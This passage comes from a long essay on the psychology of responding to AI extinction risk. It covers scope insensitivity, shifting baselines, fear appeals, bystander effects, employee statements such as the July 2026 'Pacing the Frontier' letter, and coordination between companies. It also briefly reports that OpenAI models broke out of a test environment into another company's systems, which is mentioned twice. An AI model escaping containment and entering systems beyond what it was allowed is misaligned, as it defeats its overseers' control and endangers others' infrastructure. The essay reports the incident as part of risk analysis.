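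Scores also can't identify good forecasters until they cover many questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professionals narrowly beat a team of AI forecasting programs over a season, but the gap was far too small to rule out luck. Larger records are more informative. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

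A fixed schedule for revising forecasts makes it harder to ignore new evidence. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project announced a tentative plan to update its forecasts quarterly. Its updates in April, August and November all moved the forecasts earlier. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is only a weak sign that the group had been adjusting too slowly. The schedule did not prevent the group from growing more confident in August, just before its largest surprise.

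LEAP also repeats some questions. When it asked panellists again after nine months how much AI would affect society by 2040, 74% gave an answer within one point of their first on a ten-point scale. That could reflect stubbornness or a stable view of the long run, and nobody can score the answers until 2040. Shorter-term questions give quicker feedback, but they become less useful as models improve. Models already score 94% on FrontierMath, so it can register little further progress, and forecasters will need harder tests. METR's evaluators face the same difficulty. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

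## Keeping attention on a threat that is hard to feel

A person can know how fast AI is improving, estimate the danger honestly and still feel very little about it. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, asks readers to imagine a cheap new kind of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. Wiggins expects that most people would want to hold off, yet Hubinger's estimate of a similar risk from AI within only ten years has provoked a much weaker reaction. Wiggins attributes this to the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by the feelings it arouses. Nuclear power brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while AI seems to many people like something that makes daily life a little easier.

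Wiggins gives no data, and some people are calm about AI because they find such estimates preposterous. But psychologists have tested parts of Wiggins's explanation in other settings, with mixed results.

### Why larger numbers bring little extra concern

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to feel little more concern when far more lives are at stake. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

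An extra candle is easier to notice in a dark room than in a bright one. The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks people respond to deaths in a similar way, and calls this psychic numbing. Suppose concern rises by one unit each time the number of deaths grows tenfold. A disaster that kills a thousand people then produces 3 units of concern, and one that kills all 8 billion produces 9.9. Extinction would feel about three times as bad, although it would kill eight million times as many people. In a 1997 study by Slovic and colleagues, people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000, so they seemed to care about the share of people saved as well as the number.

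Slovic has also suggested that compassion can fall as the number of victims rises, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a 2007 study by Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people gave an average of $2.38 to help one hungry girl after seeing her picture, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in 2023 with about a thousand people, they found no such difference. A 2016 review by Lee and Feeley had already found that the average effect across many experiments was tiny, a correlation of 0.05.

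Responding the same way to small and large numbers isn't always a mistake. Someone who can spare $80 for wildlife can't pay $8,000 just because there are a hundred times as many birds. They may also have thought they were being asked how much they care about birds in general.

### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chooses the second thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because it also removes every future generation.

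Only 23% of the British participants chose the second difference. Other participants considered the same three outcomes for zebras, or a catastrophe that made people infertile without killing anyone. Some read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and some read that the survivors' descendants would have a very long and wonderful future.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
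|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most of these differences also appeared in the American sample, but the infertility result was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term unless something reminds them of it.

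The majority's answer is arithmetically correct, though, if only people alive today count. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Half of the British participants and most of the Americans still gave this answer after the reminder, even though it came close to telling them what the researchers had in mind. A person who holds this view can still want to prevent extinction, since it would kill 8 billion people.

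In the first survey reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, but said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. In China the two figures were 15% and 40%.

The answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, and the median participant wanted 11% of the world's income spent on it. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. People may therefore be sincere both in calling extinction a top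 priority and in ranking five other issues above it.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. Some participants first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered the median probability of human extinction at which they would make it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change their answers when they weighed extinction against other issues. Training participants for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply an event's probability by its consequences did not change those answers either. The researchers suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. But the two untreated groups, both American, differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, so the answers may depend more on the survey's design than on settled convictions.

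### When the unusual becomes normal

Even when a warning arouses concern, that concern may not last. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of scientists took the fish stocks of its youth as normal, and so missed the long decline. He called this "shifting baselines". Baselines can also shift within a few years.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. It compared how often people in each county tweeted about the weather with that county's recent and earlier temperatures. People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but unusual cold stopped drawing extra tweets after it had recurred for about five years. The results suggest that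 people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years ago.

People had stopped remarking on the weather, but they were apparently still suffering from it. Extreme temperatures make the language of tweets on other subjects more negative, and this effect was still there after five to ten years.

If temperatures rise steadily by 0.04°C a year and people compare each year with the weather of five years earlier, they will always see a rise of 0.2°C, however much the climate has warmed in total. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of the baseline people use to a projection with very high emissions and found that about a quarter of years this century would seem cooler than expected.

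AI could have a similar effect. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will always be eight times what it was a year earlier, and each year's progress may seem no more remarkable than the last. Nobody has measured how quickly people's expectations of AI adjust. Tweets about weather also reflect what people talk about more than what they believe, and people can notice a change without concluding anything from it. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* surveyed 1,605 people. Those who had lived through more record-breaking days were more likely to think the year had been hot, but no more likely to believe in climate change.

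The economist Anthony Downs described a similar loss of public interest in political issues. In his 1972 article on the "issue-attention cycle", a problem exists for years before a dramatic event alarms the public, which is at first confident of solving it. People then discover how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Some become discouraged, some get bored, and others feel threatened by the subject and stop thinking about it. Public attention then moves to another issue.

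Downs expected this cycle for problems that harm only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people, and are no longer exciting. AI fits the first two so far, but it keeps producing exciting news. The cycle has no fixed length, which makes it hard to disprove. The polls of September and October 2026 are too close together to show whether concern about AI is following it. Downs also observed that agencies and programmes founded while interest is high usually survive its decline. A few months of public alarm could therefore have a lasting effect if a government used them to set up a permanent body for testing AI models.

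Fading concern can also be a sensible response to evidence. Someone who expected ChatGPT to cause a disaster within a year of its release, and saw none, had reason to worry less about AI in the short term.

### Whether worries compete

People might also lose interest in one danger because they have begun to worry about another. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, this happens because a person's capacity for worry is limited.

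Covid-19 tested the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, because it gave almost everyone a new worry at once. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked reported worries, Twitter and the news in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about the virus, they paid less attention to climate change, but they did not worry about it less. This result went against a hypothesis that one of the researchers, the psychologist Elke Weber, had helped to popularise. In Norway, *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (2022) found a small but significant fall in climate worry between January 2020 and January 2021, mainly among people born before 1980. Other events that year may have contributed, since there was no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic.

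The same question arises in the debate about AI, where critics such as Lennard call talk of extinction a distraction from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, or read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

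Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. This effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

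These results are good evidence that warnings about extinction don't crowd out people's other worries. However, people can rate every risk highly in a survey, while a legislature has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that attention to AI's present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. That attention might have grown faster without the discussion of existential risk, but critics who claim this need evidence.

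### A lake that froze or didn't

Communicators can sometimes make gradual change easier to notice by displaying it differently. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the trends in both graphs equally strong.

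People who saw the lake graph rated climate change's effect on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake graph group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though they hadn't seen any temperatures. The researchers found a similar difference with records from five real lakes.

Part of the effect comes from an illusion of sudden change. Suppose a lake's chance of freezing falls steadily from 90% to 10% over 80 years. It freezes in most of the early winters and few of the late ones, so the record seems to change suddenly somewhere in the middle. In a follow-up experiment, 73% of people who saw a lake graph and 56% of those who saw a temperature graph thought it contained a sudden change, though neither kind did. Emotion may also have contributed, since a lake that no longer freezes means no skating. Liu and colleagues recommend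 showing both graphs together where possible, which seems right if the aim is to inform people as well as move them.

A similar display for AI might list tasks and mark whether any model could complete each one unaided in a given year. It would be easier to grasp than a curve of task lengths, but also easier to abuse, because someone could alarm people by choosing tasks that models had only just mastered or reassure them by choosing tasks just out of reach. The lake is a fair example because freezing makes a practical difference to the people who live there, and the AI tasks should matter to people in the same way. The study measured opinions immediately after people saw a graph, so it can't show whether the effect lasts or leads anyone to act.

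### Fear and the ability to act

Many people who warn about AI hope that fear will lead to action. In 1992 the health communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of when it does. A person who hears a frightening message first judges whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If not, they ignore it. If so, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could take it. When they judge efficacy to be high, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they try to control their fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. On this account, frightening people who can't do anything about a threat may be worse than saying nothing.

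The largest test of this idea is a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, which combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The typical person who received a frightening message therefore scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not.

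Witte was right that efficacy helps, but the backfire Witte predicted did not appear. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect even without any statement about efficacy, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals made things worse. A smaller 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues was closer to Witte's view. It used only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and found that threats changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Fear may therefore change people's thinking more easily than their behaviour.

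Most of this research concerns health, where, unlike with AI, people can usually protect themselves by stopping smoking or having a test. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92% of Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. But when asked who could reduce it meaningfully, they rated governments 5.8 on a seven-point scale and typical citizens only 3.0. A warning about AI that doesn't give its audience anything to do will probably have a weaker effect than the average fear appeal, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to backfire.

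Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better for actions people take once than for those they must repeat. Frightening the public may therefore be a poor way to keep it engaged for years, and some worried people also report despair and burnout. A warning might achieve more if it came with a request for a single step, such as writing to a legislator before a particular vote.

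### Jobs and children, or extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigns should start with harms people can easily picture. Its two lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's stated purpose is to build public pressure for AI regulation.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling reason to take an action such as signing a petition, and which the least. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six.

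This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether any of them work. One of the six themes has to come last even if all are persuasive, and participants could not sign a real petition. Each theme also had only three messages, which is few to represent it. One odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, and better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher.

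The paper's psychological explanation is less well supported than its ranking. It relies partly on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. When laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project (2022) repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, they did not find the effect. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate in messages about AI.

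They also hope that anger about jobs or chatbots will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would help against catastrophic risks. But they recognise that such a campaign could win age limits for chatbots and go no further. A voter who joins because of jobs may reasonably be satisfied with a law that protects jobs and does nothing about extinction. It may also be dishonest for campaigners to emphasise one danger mainly because they fear another. They can avoid this by saying what worries them most and choosing policies that would be worthwhile for either reason.

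### A survey of 89 people at Harvard

An event at Harvard in March 2026 seems to be evidence for the opposite. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. The audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. In one question, they estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

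Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who completed both surveys. People chose from seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range. Sixty-one per cent did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it.

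The attendees were unusual in that they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16% average among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The results cover only half of the roughly 180 people who attended. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results exaggerate the rise.

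The study also had no control group, which its list of limitations doesn't mention. Some people might have given a higher answer the second time after any hour spent thinking about AI, or because they felt that a higher answer was expected. Kestin and Soares mention social pressure but still conclude that the event produced the change. They report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the 29 rises and 6 falls, but it doesn't show whether the change was due to the arguments or to the other possible causes.

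Soares also had an interest in the outcome, as co-author of both the book and the study. So did Trippenbach and colleagues, since a foundation that plans campaigns about everyday harms benefits from evidence that such campaigns work. Both teams describe their methods openly enough for others to repeat the work.

Their findings are compatible, because a single sentence about extinction may be a poor way to win over a stranger even if an hour of argument moves some people who came to hear it. Neither study followed people for even a week or recorded anything they did. A better experiment would recruit members of the public and randomly assign them to an hour on extinction, an hour on jobs or an hour on an unrelated subject. Three months later, the researchers would record how many in each group had contacted a legislator and what they had asked for.

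## Why groups wait for someone else to move first

The Harvard audience answered anonymously, so nobody had to look frightened in front of others. People more often hear a warning in a group, where they can see how calmly everyone else is reacting.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. Of the students alone in the room, 75% reported the smoke. Others sat with two actors who, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook, glanced up at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. Only 10% of these students reported it. In a third version all three people were real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups, according to Yudkowsky's *Bystander Apathy*.

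That 38% is lower than it looks, because only one person in each group had to report the smoke. If three people each independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, of groups. We would expect a rate of 38% if each person's chance had fallen to about 15%. With only eight groups, the true rate could easily be 20% or 60%, but it is very unlikely to be 98%.

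People may have stayed in their seats because the two others could see the smoke and kept writing, which suggested it wasn't a fire. They may also have feared looking foolish. Latané and Darley preferred the first explanation. In their report, quoted by Grace (2021), many of the students who stayed said afterwards that they had thought the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two had thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all denied having paid much attention to the others. Embarrassment could still have played a part, because someone afraid of making a fuss has a reason to decide that nothing is wrong.

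Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately worry but each takes the others' calm as real. A student might at first think the smoke is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If people react to dangerous smoke 75% of the time and to harmless smoke 5% of the time, seeing two others stay calm should lower the student's estimate of the danger from 50% to about 6%. But if being with others makes people react to dangerous smoke only 15% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%. A student who assumes that each person judged alone, when they were watching one another, would therefore underestimate the danger.

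A third mechanism is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the job to someone else. In another of the pair's experiments, participants heard a person in another room apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went to help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Participants couldn't see the others, so they couldn't have been reassured by anyone looking calm.

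Later research is more favorable to bystanders. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. Someone intervened about 90% of the time, and this was most likely when the most people were present. That is compatible with each person being more hesitant in a crowd. If ten people each have only a 20% chance of stepping in, at least one will do so 89% of the time. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues also found that the bystander effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. But a fight is easy to recognize, while the evidence about AI is more ambiguous, like the smoke in the earlier experiment.

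### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) applied the experiment to AI with general abilities like a human's. He observed that people leave when a fire alarm rings, although most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of a fire. He concluded that alarms work mainly by creating common knowledge (everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on), which lets people leave without looking cowardly.

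Yudkowsky predicted that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AI. Even inventors often fail to see what is coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. AI researchers spend their days on problems that are hard with current tools, so the work will feel difficult to them until very late. Yudkowsky wrote that the smoke "is always going to be arguable", because people can explain away each new achievement by saying that the task was easier than it had seemed. Sometimes they are right. Yudkowsky thinks the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion mostly showed that a machine could play chess without general intelligence.

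Grace agrees that embarrassment slows people down, but thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms, because people often ignore them. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that alarms help mostly by waking people who haven't noticed the fire. They also work in schools and dormitories, where an authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave.

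Groups can also become worried without an alarm. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says yes, and a third gets up to look. Grace thinks society responded to several dangers in roughly this way. A few scientists worried about early genetic engineering experiments, and their concern spread, despite opposition from colleagues, until researchers met at Asilomar to discuss precautions. A small group's concern about the ozone layer led to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, after which several countries banned the chemicals that damage it.

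These cases show that groups can act on ambiguous evidence, but not how often they do so in time, because Grace listed dangers that came to mind, and dangers that everyone ignored are harder to recall. Grace suspects that people will act together on AI too late.

Grace questions whether the groups in the experiment were wrong at all, and that doubt is harder to answer. The smoke was harmless, as the students who stayed had said. Three people have more information than one, and people on their own may be too easily alarmed. Sounding an alarm can also be a mistake. In 2022 *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* urged leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds work on AI risk, to declare that human-level AI was near. Its author soon retracted the post as "rash and ill-conceived", but stood by the forecast behind it.

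Events since 2017 support part of Yudkowsky's prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that AI has mastered Go, passed Turing tests and learned to drive. People had once proposed each of these as a sign that general intelligence was near, but most observers did not treat them as signs when they happened. Yudkowsky also expected that calling general AI imminent would stay embarrassing until very shortly before it arrived. By 2026 the heads of several leading companies were openly saying it was imminent. That counts against his prediction only if general AI is not near, so nobody can judge this part yet.

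### What AI researchers would say in public

The computer scientist Andrew Critch describes the social pressure on academics in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. In 2018 Critch drafted a research agenda on preventing AI from causing human extinction. It included a passage on biases that might lead developers to misjudge their own systems, such as the illusion of control (overestimating how much one can influence an outcome) and escalation of commitment (continuing with a failing design because one has already invested so much in it). A prospective co-author asked Critch to remove the passage because academic AI researchers would not be familiar enough with cognitive science. Critch removed it, but the co-author later withdrew anyway.

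The reason given for the cut may have been sound editorial advice, and it had nothing to do with embarrassment. But in explaining the wider problem, Critch writes that academics were afraid of looking weird, so getting them to agree on any acknowledgement of the risk was "like pulling teeth" even in 2018. This was a major reason he reduced his university post to about one day a week in 2022.

Yudkowsky tells a similar story about a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. The majority's confidence about the distant future seems to have been partly put on for the people in the room.

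Critch and Yudkowsky both wanted more alarm, so they may have been too quick to see fear in colleagues who simply disagreed. But researchers expressed some worry in private. In a survey by Grace and others, the median machine-learning expert gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Pluralistic ignorance would explain why people who gave that answer said little in public, but they might instead have thought 5% too speculative to announce. One way to find out is to ask researchers what they think their colleagues believe and see whether they guess too low.

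### How private worry becomes common knowledge

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behaviour may reveal little about its members. Suppose 100 employees all think their company is moving too fast. One will say so regardless of the others, one will speak after hearing one colleague, one after hearing two, and so on up to the last, who needs to hear 99. The first person speaks, which prompts the second, and eventually all 100 have spoken. But if the person who needed to hear one colleague needs to hear two instead, the first person speaks and nobody follows. The employees are almost equally worried in both cases, but an outsider would see all 100 object in the first case and only one in the second.

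A joint statement can solve this problem because all the signers' names appear at once. Each signer also knows that the others know who signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate.

The same process can spread a groundless fear. If the first speaker is wrong and the rest join in because so many others already have, 100 speakers provide no more evidence than one. A long list of names shows that people are willing to be seen holding a view, but readers should still ask how many reached it independently.

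### The statements of 2023 and 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Its signers included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two other nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the 2026 statement, according to Notebookcheck.

| | May 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
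| Signers | Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies soon after publication, and 1,386 later |
| Danger | Extinction | AI progress that outruns people's ability to understand or control it |
| Request | That the world make reducing the risk a priority | That the US government support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development |

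A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei, Hubinger, Coxon and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. Six weeks after signing this cautious joint request, Coxon resigned with a much blunter warning. Of the signers, 267 were anonymous. Some of them may have feared their employers, though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

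In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The other employees' silence is hard to interpret, because some will have disagreed and others may never have considered signing.

The 2023 signers mentioned extinction but asked nobody in particular to do anything, while the 2026 signers made a specific request without mentioning extinction. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not yet ask any company to slow down. Soares complained that the wording was too soft. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by saying that it could help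 create better commutes. He also thought a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches when a signer meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording, because a request to be able to "stop" would have lost many signatures.

Vague wording attracts signers, but only what the signers endorsed becomes common knowledge. After July 2026, everyone at these companies could know that many colleagues wanted the option of slowing down, but they could not tell from the statement how many feared extinction.

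The effect of either statement is hard to judge. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety five months after the 2023 statement, but ChatGPT had already got governments' attention. The timing of the 2026 statement is just as ambiguous. A week before it, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a coordinated way to pause AI development.

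The statement most clearly affected people who write about policy. It prompted Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to spend most of a week on proposals for American regulation, which they published on 5 August as *How to pace the US frontier*. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, the first reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) describes the reaction of policymakers as mixed.

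### When knowing is not enough

Common knowledge helps only if people want to act once they know that others will. Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rivals do. If that is right, a company that learns its rivals are also worried still has the same reason to race.

Take two companies that each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that slows down alone gets 0. If the one that races alone gets 4, racing is always better, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But suppose it gets only 2, because a rushed AI might kill the winner too. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability s, slowing down is worth 3s and racing is worth 2s + (1 − s), or s + 1. Slowing down is better when

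3s > s + 1, which simplifies to s > 1/2.

A public statement that raised s from 40% to 60% would then change the decision. So executives who think winning the race could destroy them have more to gain from such statements than executives who expect to get rich. But a company could promise to slow down and then race in secret, which would lower s again. Nolan reports that companies therefore want government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and holds everyone to the same rules.

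### Conditional pledges and anonymous surveys

A conditional pledge is a promise to act if enough others make the same promise. Several US states have passed a law of this kind. They will give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote only once states with a majority of the electors have joined, so no state has to go first.

In the second of Granovetter's two companies, a pledge would raise the number of employees who speak from one to 100, without anyone becoming more worried. Each employee would tell an organiser, in confidence, how many colleagues would have to speak before they did. The organiser would publish the names only after finding that everyone's condition would be met if all 100 spoke together. AI researchers could use such a pledge for something more demanding than a statement, such as refusing to work on a system until outsiders had tested it.

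A conditional pledge requires trust in the organiser, and some people may sign because they expect it never to take effect. If the condition is too demanding, the pledge will fail even when many people are willing to act, and news of the failure could make them feel more alone. People can also break their promises once the pledge takes effect.

Anonymous surveys are less risky for respondents, and they give cautious people something to cite besides their own fear. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, cites a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers saw a significant chance of an extremely bad outcome. But anonymity doesn't make answers reliable. In an earlier survey of 352 researchers that Yudkowsky discusses, those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it within 44 years, while those asked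 about every occupation gave 121 years. Yudkowsky attributes the gap to guesswork and to respondents' sense of which answer was respectable. The second group had also just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have pushed their last answer later.

A survey also can't show who would act on their opinion, so it is best used when people don't know what their colleagues think. If they already know and are still waiting, a pledge is more suitable. For meetings, Grace suggests the even simpler method of having people discuss a worry in pairs before anyone raises it with the whole room. One colleague is easier to approach than fifty, and two worried people can speak up together.

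### Signing instead of acting

Critics of public letters suspect that signing makes people feel they have done their part. Experiments published by Kristofferson, White and Peloza in 2014 give this some support. People who made a small gesture for a cause in public were less likely to help it afterwards than people who made the gesture in private, apparently because they had already made a good impression. But those experiments concerned ordinary good causes, and a researcher who signs a statement about an employer's industry risks more than someone who wears a charity's badge.

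The July 2026 signers asked a government to act, so they could sign without changing anything about their own work. One reader of Mowshowitz's article argued that employees' letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023 after the board dismissed him. The reader expected a letter aimed at US policy to fail, as physicists' letters against nuclear weapons had. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters give them cover to act when they aren't sure what matters.

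Executives' signatures deserve more suspicion than those of junior staff, because a company can cite them as proof of responsibility while continuing to compete. Karpf observes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. That doesn't make Amodei insincere, since someone who believes a company can't safely slow down alone would also sign and keep working. Schulman said in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. They could do that without slowing down first, so it is fairer to judge executives' signatures by whether their companies have started this work than by whether they have stopped competing.

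## When near misses are read as proof of safety

A week before the July 2026 statement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. People disagree about whether this was a near miss (an event that could have ended in disaster and did not, partly by luck) or a minor security breach. Even people who agree that an event was a near miss can take it either as a warning that disaster came close or as reassurance that it didn't happen.

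### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint, with the second as a backup for the first.

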